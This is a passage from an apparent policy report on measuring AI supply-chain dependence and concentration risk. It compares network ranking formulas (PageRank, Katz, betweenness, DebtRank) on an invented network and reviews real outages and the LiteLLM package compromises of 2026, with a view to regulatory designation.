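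The AI Agent Index links named agents to their models, but Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 227 of its 1,350 fields. Only four of the 30 developers responded with substantive comments. The index's findings also explain why better logs wouldn't be enough. Twelve of the agents either give customers no way to monitor usage or only warn them when they reach a limit, so a letting agency might be unable to count its own calls. Only seven agents publish stable identifiers that let websites and tool servers recognise them, and six present themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser, so a tool server's operator may be unable to tell which agents depend on the server.

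### Why downloads and stars won't do

Stars, which are bookmarks on the code-sharing site GitHub, are a weak basis for link weights, though they and download counts are free, public and available for almost everything. The median server in Kraishan's census had one star and 7,156 had none, so stars can't be used to rank about half of the servers he scanned. They were also almost unrelated to the number of security problems his scanner found, with a rank correlation of 0.008.

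Downloads mostly measure how often people and machines fetch something. A team that rebuilds its software 200 times a day may fetch the same package 200 times, while a hospital that installed the package two years ago and still relies on it adds nothing to this month's count. The number of hosts that offer a model is also a poor measure of how much people rely on it. Li and colleagues found that a fair number of hosts offered QwQ-32B, an older reasoning model, but it received little traffic.

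Even a perfect count of users can rank servers incorrectly. Suppose 2,000 firms use a search server and each would lose 2% of its function without it, while 100 firms use a payment server and each would lose 80%. If the firms are equally valuable, the total loss would be equivalent to the function of 40 firms for the search server (2,000 × 0.02) and 80 for the payment server (100 × 0.8). The search server's failure would therefore do half as much damage, even though it has 20 times as many users.

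The weight is hard to observe because it measures the effect of an outage that usually hasn't happened. Users can estimate it, but past outages and rehearsals provide better evidence. If the repair agent normally arranges 100 visits a day but only ten when its model is down all day, the weight is about 1 − 10/100 = 0.9. An orchestrator could calculate this for its customers from its own logs, as long as it kept running during the outage.

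### The smallest reporting scheme that would work

No regulator collects link data on AI across the economy. Asking every business for full link records would be far too expensive, and a ranking doesn't need them. A much smaller scheme could combine three sources, with thresholds that a regulator would have to adjust after a trial year.

To map the links, any model host, orchestrator or tool server with at least 1,000 business customers in the EU would file a list of those customers, using standard company codes and broad bands for call volume. It would also list its own suppliers, the model versions it offers and the permissions it holds. Smaller resellers would only have to tell their supplier how many business customers they have. These counts would show when, for example, 150 small orchestrators all sell access to the same model, which the reach reports proposed by Röttger and colleagues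 could miss.

Critical operators, such as hospitals and power companies, would provide the most important weights in the dependency network. Each would name the five AI services whose loss would hurt it most. For each service, it would report what share of its function it would lose, how long switching to a backup would take, and when it last rehearsed the switch. If several operators named the same small supplier, the regulator could ask that supplier for a report even if it had fewer than 1,000 customers.

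For everyone else, the regulator could draw 200 customers at random from a large supplier's list and ask each for the same three facts. Because a link weight lies between 0 and 1, the average from 200 answers would normally be within 0.07 of the true average, if those who answer are typical. A letting agency that uses a service with 5,000 customers would have a 4% chance of getting the form in any year.

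The sample can't replace the operators' reports. If five of those 5,000 customers are hospitals, a random sample of 200 would miss all five about 80% of the time. With 2,000 critical operators and samples for the 50 largest services, the regulator would collect about 20,000 link weights a year. A small team could process these if most of the checks were automated.

A full report once a year should be enough, with an update within 30 days when a large supplier changes its host or starts to rely on a new supplier. Firms with nothing new to report could confirm their previous answers. Belgium's financial markets regulator, the FSMA, introduced this option for DORA registers in 2026 and also cut the number of companies that had to file, according to its *DORA Register of Information on third-party ICT service providers*. Tool server versions change too often for this timetable, so the regulator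 would do better to copy them automatically from the public registry, especially if the registry adopted Kraishan's recommendation to record tool definitions for each version.

The scheme would need new legislation, because the AI Office's powers over model providers don't extend to a tool server that contains no model, or to the businesses in the sample.

### Trade secrets and target lists

Suppliers will object to handing over their customer lists, which are among their most valuable assets. Bommasani and colleagues reply that competitors often know this kind of information already, so secrecy mainly keeps it from the public. That argument is fair for large partnerships, which companies announce themselves, but less convincing for a firm's lack of a fallback, which the firm might not want its own customers to know about.

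Confidential filing addresses most of this objection. Financial firms already send their registers to supervisors, and the public sees only the resulting list of designated suppliers. A regulator could still publish useful aggregate figures. Li and colleagues kept their request logs private because the logs contained sensitive details about customers, and released relative volumes instead. Dividing every figure by the same number hides the totals but leaves each model's share unchanged, so outsiders can still calculate how concentrated the market is.

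Small groups need extra protection. If only three firms in a sector use a service, each can learn a lot about the other two from the sector's average. The regulator could withhold any figure based on fewer than ten customers, or on a group where one customer makes up more than half the volume.

The security objection is more serious. A complete map would show attackers where 3,000 businesses depend on one obscure tool server, perhaps run by two people. Kraishan faced a small version of this problem when he released his data. He replaced the servers' names with salted hashes, which are codes computed from each name plus a secret value, and withheld the entries that seemed to contain working passwords. The registry has only 21,643 names, so without the secret value anyone could compute the code for every name and look for matches.

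A regulator can't anonymise its own copy of the map, since it has to know whom to contact. It can limit the damage from a leak by storing permissions and fallbacks separately from the list of links. Publishing a designation also reveals part of the map. That hardly matters for Microsoft or Google, whose importance is obvious, but for a small tool server the regulator might delay publication until the supplier has had time to improve its security.

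Secrecy also protects less than it seems to. Kraishan downloaded the whole official registry through its public interface, in 727 pages of results, and an attacker could do the same and look for shared hosts and packages. The public data doesn't include the customers' names or how badly each customer would suffer, so those fields most need confidential treatment.

Defenders also need the map. *Ollama in the Wild* used its results to identify the networks where warnings would reach the most exposed servers. Bommasani and colleagues note that the US road safety agency, which has recalled more than 390 million cars, can trace a defective part across manufacturers, whereas AI has no equivalent body to pass on a warning. If someone took over a popular tool server, its operator might not know which businesses to tell. A regulator that held the customer lists in confidence could warn those businesses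 the same day without publishing anything.

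## Computing a ranking of model providers, tool servers and orchestrators

A regulator that has a map and its link weights still has to choose a formula for ranking suppliers, and different formulas can put different suppliers at the top. A small invented network illustrates the differences. It has two model providers (A and B), an orchestrator that acts as a gateway (G), a tool server that takes payments (T) and four services that sell to the public. S1 arranges repairs for letting agencies, S2 handles refunds for online shops, S3 keeps accounts and S4 translates documents.

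The table gives each service's value and the share of its function that each user loses when a direct supplier fails completely.

| User | Value | Without A | Without B | Without G | Without T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1, repairs | 0.4 | – | – | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| S2, refunds | 0.3 | – | – | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| S3, accounts | 0.2 | 1.0 | – | – | 0.6 |
| S4, translation | 0.1 | – | 1.0 | – | – |
| G, orchestrator | 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | – | – |

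The values are shares of everything the four services provide, so they add up to 1. G has no value of its own because its work is already included in S1 and S2, and a separate value would count a lost repair twice. A, B and T have no values of their own for the same reason.

If only A's model took more than 10^25 FLOP to train, the AI Act's compute test picks out A alone.

In the formulas below, j is a supplier and i is one of its users. W_ij is the weight of the link from j to i, and v_i is the value of i.

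### Counting dependents

The simplest score is the number of direct dependents:

D_j = number of users i with W_ij > 0

T has three direct dependents and A, B and G have two each, so T ranks first and the rest tie. This count weights S4 and S1 equally, although S1 is worth four times as much, and it ignores the services that use A and B through G.

Its advantage is that researchers can already compute it, at least roughly, for tool servers. Tounoussi, Sayagh and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-Eco*, searched public code repositories for the configuration files in which projects list the tool servers they use. They found 9,200 entries and matched 5,975 to known servers, which gave 5,138 distinct project-server pairs. Their dataset contains 78,302 candidate servers, so fewer than 7% can have a known dependent. Some of the rest are probably unused, and others may serve companies that keep their configuration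 files private. Tounoussi and colleagues also warn that a listed server may never be called, and that they have not yet measured the matches' accuracy.

A broader count includes indirect dependents. *Modeling Dependency-Propagated Ecosystem Impact of Changes in Maintenance Activities* (Tsakpinis, Schwenger and Pretschner, 2026) uses such a count for 718,750 packages in the main library of Python software. It multiplies a simulated change in how well developers maintain a package by the number of packages that rely on it, directly or through others. About 80% of the total effect came from 730 packages. If dependence on AI tools is similarly concentrated, a regulator could cover most of the risk with a short list.

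This method gives every dependent the same weight, however little it uses the package. In the invented network, A, B and T each have three services downstream and G has two, so G ranks last. Yet the two most valuable services would mostly stop working if G failed.

### PageRank and Katz scores

PageRank, which Google first used to rank web pages, counts a link for more if it comes from an important node. Applied to dependence, it gives a supplier a high score if important users rely on it:

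P_j = (1 − d)/N + d × Σ_i P_i × W_ij / Σ_k W_ik

N is the number of nodes, eight here, and d is a constant, usually 0.85. Every node starts with the same small amount. Each node's score then flows to its suppliers in proportion to the link weights, or equally to all nodes if it has no suppliers. The calculation repeats until the scores settle.

In the invented network, A scores 0.211, B 0.179, G 0.155 and T 0.151. B ranks second mainly because of S4, which has no other supplier and so passes its whole score to B. The formula divides each weight by the user's total, so B's score would be the same even if S4 would lose only 1% of its function without B. A regulator needs to know how much a user would lose without a supplier, but PageRank measures only how the user's dependence is divided among its suppliers.

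The ranking improves to G, A, T, B if each service starts with an amount equal to its value and the suppliers start with nothing. But the calculation still divides by the total, so small and large losses can count the same.

PageRank also depends on the direction of the links. When Cen and colleagues restricted their map of AI organisations to relationships in which one organisation supplies another, Google, Amazon and Nvidia had almost the same number of organisations within two steps downstream (1,019, 1,018 and 1,017). OpenAI had the highest PageRank, at 0.0333, while Nvidia had only 0.0111. Such a low score for a large supplier would be expected if the links ran from supplier to user, because the score then flows towards customers. Anyone using PageRank to find critical suppliers should first check that the links run from user to supplier.

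Cen and colleagues also used SpringRank, which estimates how far upstream each organisation is, and the chip manufacturer TSMC ranked first. That makes sense for a supply chain, but a stoppage at TSMC wouldn't interrupt any boiler repairs that week, because the chips already in data centres would keep running.

*Designing Domain-Specific Agents via Hierarchical Task Abstraction Mechanism* (2025) uses PageRank inside an agent system, combining it with a count of outgoing links to estimate how hard it would be to change one of the agent's tools. *Internet 3.0* (2025) proposes a related ranking of agents based on logs of the calls between them. It combines how often other agents call an agent with how well it performs, which is useful for choosing an agent. Performance is not relevant to designation, because a mediocre payment server that nobody can replace is a greater concern than an excellent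 one with ten alternatives.

A Katz score keeps the absolute size of the losses. This version also includes the value of each service:

K_j = Σ_i W_ij × (v_i + β × K_i)

A supplier's score counts the direct losses it would cause, plus a share β of the losses those users would cause in turn. With β = 0.5, G scores 0.60, T 0.51, A 0.35 and B 0.16. Discounting by β lowers the scores of model providers, because much of the harm from their failure passes through an orchestrator. The discount is hard to justify for outages, since the link weights already account for how much each step reduces the loss.

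Setting β to 1 removes the discount, but losses can then exceed 100% when the network contains a loop. Suppose G bills its customers through T, T runs its fraud checks through G, and each would lose 0.9 of its function without the other. When G fails, T loses 0.9, then G loses another 0.81, then T loses another 0.729, and so on. T's losses add up to about 4.7 times its entire function.

### Betweenness

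Betweenness measures how often a node lies on the shortest route between two others:

C_j = Σ over pairs (s, t) of (shortest routes from s to t through j) / (all shortest routes from s to t)

G scores 4 because it lies on the only routes from A and B to S1 and S2. A, B and T score zero because nothing in the network supplies them, so routes can start at them but not pass through them.

*Structural and Connectivity Patterns in the Maven Central Software Dependency Network* (2025) uses PageRank to find hubs in a repository of Java software and betweenness to find connectors, whose failure could break chains of dependencies. Betweenness is good for finding orchestrators that a regulator has overlooked, but it can't serve as the main ranking because it would give a score of zero to a payment server that half the economy needs.

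### DebtRank

DebtRank follows a failure through the network step by step and adds up the value lost. Battiston, Puliga and colleagues (2012), in *DebtRank*, designed it for banks. Each node has a level of distress, h, between 0 (working normally) and 1 (failed). To score a supplier, set its distress to 1 and everyone else's to 0, then repeat:

h_i(t) = min[1, h_i(t − 1) + Σ_j W_ij × h_j(t − 1)]

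The sum includes only suppliers that first became distressed in the previous step. A node therefore passes its distress on once and then stops, which prevents the endless echo between G and T. The impact score is the value lost across all the other nodes when nothing more changes:

impact score = Σ_i v_i × h_i

For a failure of A, the calculation runs as follows:

1. A fails, so its distress is 1.
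2. G loses 0.5 of its function and S3 loses all of it.
3. G passes its distress on. S1 loses 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and S2 loses 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40.
4. S1, S2 and S3 supply nobody, so the process ends.

If A failed, the value lost would be 0.4 × 0.45 + 0.3 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 1.0 = 0.50, or half of everything the four services provide. The same method gives 0.60 for G, 0.51 for T and 0.22 for B.

| Score | A | B | G | T |
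|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct dependents | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Services downstream | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| PageRank | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Katz (β = 0.5) | 0.35 | 0.16 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| Betweenness | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Impact score | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.60 | 0.51 |

G and T top the impact ranking, and neither contains a model that the Act could classify. A comes third, just behind T, and is the only supplier that the compute test would identify.

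A laptop could compute the ranking in minutes. Each node passes distress on once, so a run uses each link at most once. Scoring 5,000 suppliers, with one run for each, over 20,000 links therefore takes at most 100 million small multiplications.

Battiston and colleagues tested DebtRank on the 22 largest borrowers from the Federal Reserve's emergency loans during the financial crisis. At the peak of the crisis, the average score was 0.52. Many of the banks could each have put more than 70% of the network's value in distress, although each held less than 10% of the network's assets. The correlation between a bank's size and its score stayed below 0.4. Battiston and colleagues advise caution because the banks' loans to one another were secret and they had to estimate the links from shareholdings.

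Other researchers have since applied DebtRank to real data from many countries, according to the review *Understanding Financial Contagion* (2025). The review also describes simulations by Poledna and Thurner in which taxing loans between banks by how much each added to DebtRank made large cascades less likely without reducing credit to the economy, whereas a tax based only on loan size did reduce credit.

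DebtRank can underestimate the effects of a failure because each company passes on distress only once. Suppose B rents its servers from A and would lose 0.5 of its function without them. When A fails, G immediately loses 0.5 of its function and passes that distress on. A step later, B's distress reduces G's function by another 0.1, but G can't pass on distress again, so the extra loss doesn't reach S1 and S2. DebtRank therefore gives A a score of 0.55, but the score would be 0.61 if G passed on the extra 0.1. Bardoscia, Battiston and colleagues (2015), in another paper titled *DebtRank*, developed a more general version that prevents such underestimates. A regulator should probably use it, since AI companies often supply one another.

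### What takes the place of a bank's capital

In finance, the link weight is the loss divided by the lender's capital, the buffer that absorbs it, up to a maximum of 1.

A business that uses AI agents has different buffers. It may have spare capacity at another supplier, a simpler program that can take over, or staff who can do the work by hand. The link weight is what remains after using them:

W_ij = share of i's work that needs j − share that i's buffers can take over

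Suppose G normally sends 80% of its requests to A and 20% to B. B has room for another 30% of G's traffic, so G loses 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 of its function without A. The customers who use B chose it for languages that A handles badly, so A can't take over any of their requests and G loses 0.2 without B. S1 sends every repair through G, but its staff can arrange a tenth of them by telephone, so S1 loses 1.0 − 0.1 = 0.9 of its function without G.

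A company's fallbacks are only partly like a bank's capital. A euro of capital can absorb a loss from any borrower, but a second model doesn't help when the payment server is down. Staff can cover for an agent for a day but not for a month. A bank's capital also appears in its audited accounts, while a company may not know what its fallback can handle until it tries using it.

DebtRank also assumes that a half-distressed supplier passes on half the harm. Older models of bank failures assume that a bank passes on nothing until it goes bankrupt. An orchestrator could follow either pattern or do more harm than both predict. If it loses half its capacity and turns away half the requests, DebtRank's assumption is about right, but if it accepts them all and every request times out, its customers lose the whole service.

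### How one fallback changes the order

A's rank depends heavily on w, the share of G's function that is lost when A fails. A's impact score is 0.2 + 0.6 × w. The 0.2 comes from S3, which uses A directly, and the 0.6 is everything that would stop if G failed completely.

| G's loss without A | A's impact score | A's rank |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.26 | 3rd |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 3rd |
| 1.0 | 0.80 | 1st |

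A overtakes T when G's loss exceeds about 0.52 and overtakes G when that loss exceeds about 0.67, even if A's model, training and number of customers stay the same. G's score stays at 0.60 because it depends on what S1 and S2 can do without G.

The three rows can also describe how fast G can switch. Suppose G loses everything when A goes down, until it moves its traffic to another provider and recovers fully. Over a 24-hour outage, an average loss of 0.1 means that G switches after 2.4 hours, 0.5 means that it switches after 12 hours, and 1.0 means that it can't switch within the 24 hours. In a two-hour outage, G would lose everything in all three cases, because even the fastest switch takes 2.4 hours. A regulator therefore has to choose an outage length before comparing suppliers, and might compute one ranking for an hour and another for a week.

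The values matter just as much. Suppose S4 translates for hospital patients in an emergency, and the regulator gives it half of the total value, with the other three services sharing the rest in their old proportions. B's score then rises from 0.22 to 0.57, while G falls to 0.33 and A and T to about 0.28. B moves from last to first although no link has changed. No formula can determine how many late boiler repairs are as bad as one misunderstood patient, so the regulator has to choose the values itself and publish them.

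### When a task needs every input

Call counts are a poor guide to dependence, especially when a task needs every input. If an engineer won't come unless the fee is paid, the payment server's link weight is 1.0, even if it handles only one of the agent's ten calls.

Economists face the same problem with factories. Diem, Borsos and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying firm-level economic systemic risk from nation-wide supply networks*, built a score for companies that distinguishes essential inputs from the rest. A tyre maker can't make tyres without rubber, but it can manage for a while without consultants. With everything measured as a share of its normal level, their rule for what a company can still produce is:

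output = min[scarcest essential input, β + Σ_k a_k × non-essential input k]

β is what the company can produce without any non-essential inputs, and the a_k are the contributions of each, so β and the a_k add up to 1. If the rubber supply falls to 40%, the factory makes at most 40% of its tyres, however much it has of everything else. Suppliers of the same input do add up, so losing one of two equal rubber suppliers halves the rubber.

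Diem and colleagues applied this to 2017 tax records for 91,595 Hungarian companies. They simulated the failure of each company, including the orders its suppliers would lose, and added up the lost output. The failure of any one of 32 companies would affect about 23% of the country's output. Only 165 companies would each affect more than 1%.

Size didn't explain which companies were in the top group of 32, which included some very small ones. About two thirds of the group supplied one another with essential inputs, so the failure of one would bring down the others. The rest supplied that core, so they had the same score. For most companies outside the top group, size was a fairly good guide to the score. A size threshold for AI would likewise get most of the list right but miss some of the suppliers that matter most.

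The size of the top group depended heavily on the choice of rule. When Diem and colleagues treated every input as non-essential, the top group disappeared. When they treated every input as essential, it grew to 66 companies that each affected about 42% of output. Their main estimate also assumes that customers can replace a supplier with a small market share more easily than one with a large share. Without that assumption, the top group grew from 32 companies to 743, each affecting about 30% of output.

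The invented network is just as sensitive. If every link were essential, with a weight of 1.0, A and T would each score 0.9, B would score 0.8 and G would drop from first to last at 0.7. But treating every link as essential overstates G's dependence on A, because G can send some requests to B when A is down. Losses from two models behind a gateway should add up, like losses from two rubber suppliers. When a system needs both a model and a payment service, the scarcer of the two sets the limit, as with rubber and electricity.

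The difference matters when one failure reaches a service by two routes. Suppose T also uses A's model to check for fraud and would lose half its function without it. When A fails, S1 loses 0.45 through G and 0.30 through T. DebtRank adds these to get 0.75. But if the repairs that T can't pay for are among those that G has already dropped, S1 loses only 0.45. If the two problems affect repairs independently, S1 loses 1 − 0.55 × 0.70 = 0.615.

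Across the whole network, A scores 0.70 if its losses are added together, 0.50 if they overlap completely and 0.61 if they fall at random. G scores 0.60, so A could be clearly first, behind G or narrowly first, depending on the overlap. A regulator could compute the highest and lowest figures and treat a supplier's rank as settled only if it is the same under both.

Diem and colleagues had to guess from each company's industry which inputs were essential. *Systemic risk mitigation in supply chains through network rewiring* uses the same score but takes the essential inputs from a survey of experts on 56 sectors. Similar surveys could work for AI services, but they would have to be detailed, because companies in the same industry can use very different inputs. Among 51 Hungarian makers of electronic components, Diem and colleagues found that 56% of possible pairs had no type of input in common.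 A regulator that gave every bookkeeping service the same typical weights could miss differences just as large.

Their ranking also changed quickly. Of the 32 companies in the top group in 2016, only 20 were still there a year later. Some small companies moved from negligible to extreme scores or back, possibly because they gained or lost one important customer. AI companies can change suppliers faster than factories can, so a designation based on impact would need frequent review.

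### What exists for AI so far

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published an impact score for real model providers, tool servers and orchestrators. Cen and colleagues come closest, using real organisations, but their links have no loss weights. *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (Sohail, 2026) studies how centralised remote tool servers are. A concentration index of that kind gives one figure for a whole market, so a regulator can't use it to choose which server to designate. The paper also finds that a server's login protection depends mainly on the platform that hosts it, which is a good reason to include hosting platforms as nodes.

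*Cyber-Financial Contagion* (Leytes, 2026) comes closest to providing an impact score for AI suppliers. It simulates an attacker compromising one of 60 AI vendors that serve 220 banks. The attack can spread between vendors that share a customer, each compromised vendor can disrupt the banks that use it, and badly disrupted banks pass losses to other banks. On average, an attack on a top-tier vendor caused about 8.3 times the loss of an attack on a middle-tier vendor, although the top-tier vendors were only about 3.1 times as critical by the paper's measure.

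All the vendors and banks are invented, and Leytes, who works for the financial software company NICE Actimize, warns against reading the figures as forecasts. The results also depend heavily on the assumption that an attack spreads between vendors because they share a customer. That is plausible for stolen passwords, but an ordinary outage at one model provider doesn't spread to another. The simulation is most useful as a template that a supervisor could fill with real data from bank registers.

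Experiments on small teams of AI agents provide some evidence that an agent's position affects how far its errors spread. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) planted errors in teams where one manager agent directs several workers. In a team built with the software LangGraph, an error planted in the manager spread to the whole system, while one planted in a worker spread further only if the manager adopted it. This supports giving orchestrators a high score for the effects of their wrong answers as well as their outages.

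However, a team's layout only weakly predicts exactly how far a change will spread. *ValueFlow* (2026) altered the values that one agent in a team expressed and measured the effect on the others. Across 144 combinations of value, layout and starting point, a formula based on the network and on how easily each agent was swayed explained only about 12% of the variation. An impact score should predict outages better than the spread of errors, because an agent can reject a wrong answer but can't use one that never arrives.

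## Checking the ranking against failures, missing data and gaming

In the invented network, the orchestrator G has the highest impact score (0.60), followed by the payment server T (0.51) and the model providers A (0.50) and B (0.22). T and A are so close that a small error in the data could reverse their order. Errors are likely, because much of the data comes from suppliers that would rather not be designated. A regulator should find out what would change the ranking before basing duties on it.

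### Missing links

Suppose G doesn't disclose that it relies on A. The map then shows A supplying only the bookkeeping service S3, and A's score falls from 0.50 to 0.20, just below B's. If the map instead lacks the link from T to the refund service S2, T's score falls from 0.51 to 0.36, below A's.

In this network, a simple rule gives the size of the error:

understatement = link weight × (user's value + user's own impact score)

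G has no value of its own but has an impact score of 0.60, so omitting its link to A lowers A's score by 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.30. S2 has a value of 0.3 and supplies nobody, so omitting its link to T lowers T's score by 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. A regulator with time to follow up on only a few missing links should therefore start by identifying the suppliers of the entities that already score highest.

The regulator also shouldn't count a missing answer as zero. If G admits to using A but won't reveal how heavily, A's score could be anything from 0.20 to 0.80, and the regulator can publish that range until G answers.

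The regulator can test the whole map by deleting each of its nine links in turn and recomputing the scores. The order of the four suppliers changes in six cases, but G, T and A remain the top three in eight of the nine. B displaces A only when the link from A to G is missing. A regulator that designates three suppliers would therefore get nearly the same list whichever link it missed. One that designates only two would pick a different pair in five cases.

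### Models that fail together

When G loses A, B takes over some of the traffic, and the link weight of 0.5 already allows for that. If A and B share a flaw that stops both, G has no fallback and loses everything. S1 and S2 then lose 0.9 and 0.8 of their function, and S3 and S4 lose all of theirs:

0.4 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 1.0 + 0.1 × 1.0 = 0.90

Adding A's and B's separate scores gives only 0.72. The other 0.18 comes from the 30% of G's traffic that B was supposed to take over.

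Adding the common cause to the map doesn't correct this. Suppose A and B rent servers from the same cloud host, and the regulator adds the host as a node with a link of 1.0 to each. The host scores 0.72, because the formula adds G's two losses of 0.5 and 0.2 and leaves G with 0.3 of its function. The regulator has to model the joint failure separately, with the fallback removed.

Running every pair this way shows which suppliers can substitute for each other. Of the six pairs, only A and B have a joint loss greater than the sum of their scores. For G and T, the joint loss is 0.82 and the sum is 1.11, because the sum counts some of the functions lost at S1 and S2 twice.

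Models from different developers can also make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If a question has four options, two models choosing at random among the wrong ones would agree a third of the time. The more accurate models made highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. The figure comes from test questions and may not carry over to agents that book engineers, but it suggests that B is a better fallback when A goes offline than when A gives bad answers.

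Nagaraj and Lee give a formula for the floor under the losses of a fleet with such a common exposure. They assume that each agent has its own ordinary faults and that a shared fault occasionally hits all of them. For a very large fleet, the average loss in the worst cases is:

floor = M × p / (1 − τ) + μ

M is each agent's loss in the shared fault, p is the probability of that fault, 1 − τ is the share of cases that count as the worst, and μ is the average loss from ordinary faults. The formula holds when p is no greater than 1 − τ.

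Suppose, using invented numbers, that the shared model fails in 1% of months and each agent loses 100 hours when it does, while ordinary faults take another two hours per agent every month. The average loss is three hours per agent per month. In the worst 5% of months, the average is 100 × 0.01 / 0.05 + 2 = 22 hours. Adding ten thousand agents would make the average loss from ordinary faults steadier but would not reduce the 22 hours.

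If half the fleet moves to a second model that fails just as often but independently, failures become half as large and twice as frequent. The average loss in the worst 5% of months therefore stays at 22 hours, but in the worst 1% it falls from 102 hours to about 52. A regulator that looked only at the worst 5% would wrongly conclude that a second model makes no difference.

Nagaraj and Lee also derive a threshold for contagion, which suits break-ins better than outages. If each agent connects to c others on average, and a compromise crosses each connection with probability q, the spread depends on β = c × q. An outbreak dies out after a few agents if β is below 1, but if β is above 1 it can reach a share S of the fleet, where S = 1 − e^(−βS). With five connections per agent and a 10% chance of transmission, β is 0.5 and the outbreak stays small. With a 40% chance, β is 2 and the outbreak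 can reach about 80% of the fleet.

Dividing that fleet into four sealed groups would limit an outbreak to 20%, unless the attacker starts one in every group. The calculation also assumes that connections are spread at random, but a compromised gateway may have thousands of neighbours, so a real outbreak could spread widely at a lower transmission rate. Nagaraj and Lee's parameters are only illustrative, so a regulator can use their results to choose which scenarios to run but not to set a cut-off.

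### Three suppliers that failed

Cloudflare's network carries and filters traffic between websites and their visitors. On 18 November 2025, a change to database permissions doubled the size of a file that its bot filter reads. The file exceeded a fixed limit, which crashed the software that routes customers' traffic. Cloudflare (2025) dates the first failures to 11:20 UTC, the main repair to 14:30 and full recovery to 17:06. ThousandEyes (2025), which monitors internet services, found that within minutes a significant percentage of the Cloudflare-dependent services it tracks were returning errors. *Post-Mortem*, a blog post, lists ChatGPT, Spotify and X among the services that went down.

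The failure also spread from one Cloudflare product to another. A storage service and a login service both relied on the crashed software, and errors fell when engineers bypassed it at 13:05. Customers who weren't already logged in had trouble reaching Cloudflare's control panel until 13:10, and again from 14:40 to 15:30 when a backlog of login attempts overwhelmed it. Customers who planned to log in and send their traffic elsewhere during an outage may have been unable to do so at those times.

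Some customers were still on an older version of the routing software. Their sites stayed up, but the software gave every visitor a bot score of zero, so sites that blocked suspected bots turned away real people. The same fault caused an outage for some customers and incorrect bot scores for others, and a single link weight can't represent both effects.

Little is known about how well customers' own fallbacks worked. Krebs on Security (2025) listed questions for affected firms, including whether staff had moved work to personal devices or unapproved services, and what the planned fallback would be next time. If a firm got through the day by improvising, its low losses are weak evidence that it could do so again.

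On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time, and Anthropic responded by disabling both models for every customer, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Digital Journal's *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only* (2026) reports that Anthropic said it couldn't reliably apply the restriction to foreign nationals alone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order. Access began to return on 1 July, 19 days after the order, according to Stanciuc's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (2026).

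Anthropic's other models kept working throughout, so many customers could probably switch without changing supplier. Nobody appears to have measured how much work stopped. A dependency map with one node for the whole company would have overstated the loss. A map with a node for each model would have required data on how well the older models could serve as substitutes.

The case also shows that providers can fail together for non-technical reasons. Two weeks after the order, OpenAI limited the first release of a new model to the United States, and Digital Journal's *OpenAI to launch new model after US freeze* (2026) reported a public launch only in July. The restriction applied to a new model, so no one lost a fallback they were already using. But a European firm that names OpenAI as its backup for Anthropic relies on two companies that answer to the same government.

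LiteLLM is an open-source gateway that many teams run on their own machines to reach models from several providers. Attackers got malicious code into it twice in 2026. In March, they uploaded two versions that stole passwords and keys to PyPI, the main library of Python packages. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) says these versions were available for 2 hours 32 minutes and downloaded more than 119,000 times, while FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* gives 46 minutes and 46,996 downloads. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says they were available for about 40 minutes.

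PyPI estimates that people normally install LiteLLM about 1,700 times a minute. At that rate, PyPI's figures imply that 46% of installations during the attack took a malicious version, and FutureSearch's figures imply 60%. By either estimate, about half the installations fetched the newest version available.

On 21 October, LiteLLM's own release system built, signed and published another malicious version. It stayed on PyPI for 1 hour 44 minutes, and infected containers, which are ready-to-run copies of the software, remained available for almost an hour longer, according to KIberblick's *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (2026). *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) cites the security company Wiz's count of about 49,000 downloads. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attackers were testing stolen cloud credentials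 to see which AI models they could use. They had got in with a key that LiteLLM exposed by mistake in May and never revoked.

In March, the official container was a reliable fallback because it fixed the version of every package. In October, the attackers reached the containers too, and the standard label "latest" pointed to an infected copy. Earlier versions and a private enterprise release remained safe. If a regulator had recorded the official container as a tested fallback after March, that record would have been wrong for anyone who used the "latest" label.

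The table compares how each yardstick would have treated these suppliers beforehand.

| Failure | Duration | Training compute | Reach | Dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare, November 2025 | 3 h 10 min to the main repair | No | No | Yes, if the map includes network services |
| Two Anthropic models, June 2026 | 19 days | Probably | Yes | Depends on how easily customers could switch |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | 46 min or 2 h 32 min | No | No | Yes for a break-in, no for an outage |
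| LiteLLM, October 2026 | 1 h 44 min on PyPI | No | No | Yes for a break-in, no for an outage |

The compute entry for Anthropic is marked "probably" because the company's statement includes no training figures, but leading models of 2026 were far above 10^25 FLOP. The evidence for reach is clearer because Anthropic described a model deployed to "hundreds of millions of people".

A map of models, tool servers and orchestrators could easily omit Cloudflare, which is none of these. A dependence test can miss it too. EU financial supervisors published their first list of critical technology suppliers on the day of the outage, and Cloudflare isn't on it. The list may still be correct, because the test counts only critical functions at financial firms.

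LiteLLM was visible in public data. FutureSearch found 2,337 PyPI packages that depend on it directly, 88% of which would have accepted the malicious versions in March. But an impact score based on outages would still have been close to zero, because copies on customers' machines keep running if the company disappears. The danger is that the gateway's database can contain the customer's keys for every model provider, and switching to another gateway doesn't recover a stolen key. PyPI says attackers also use stolen keys to infect further packages, which is the kind of spread the contagion threshold describes. A regulator therefore needs a separate ranking for break-ins, weighted by permissions.

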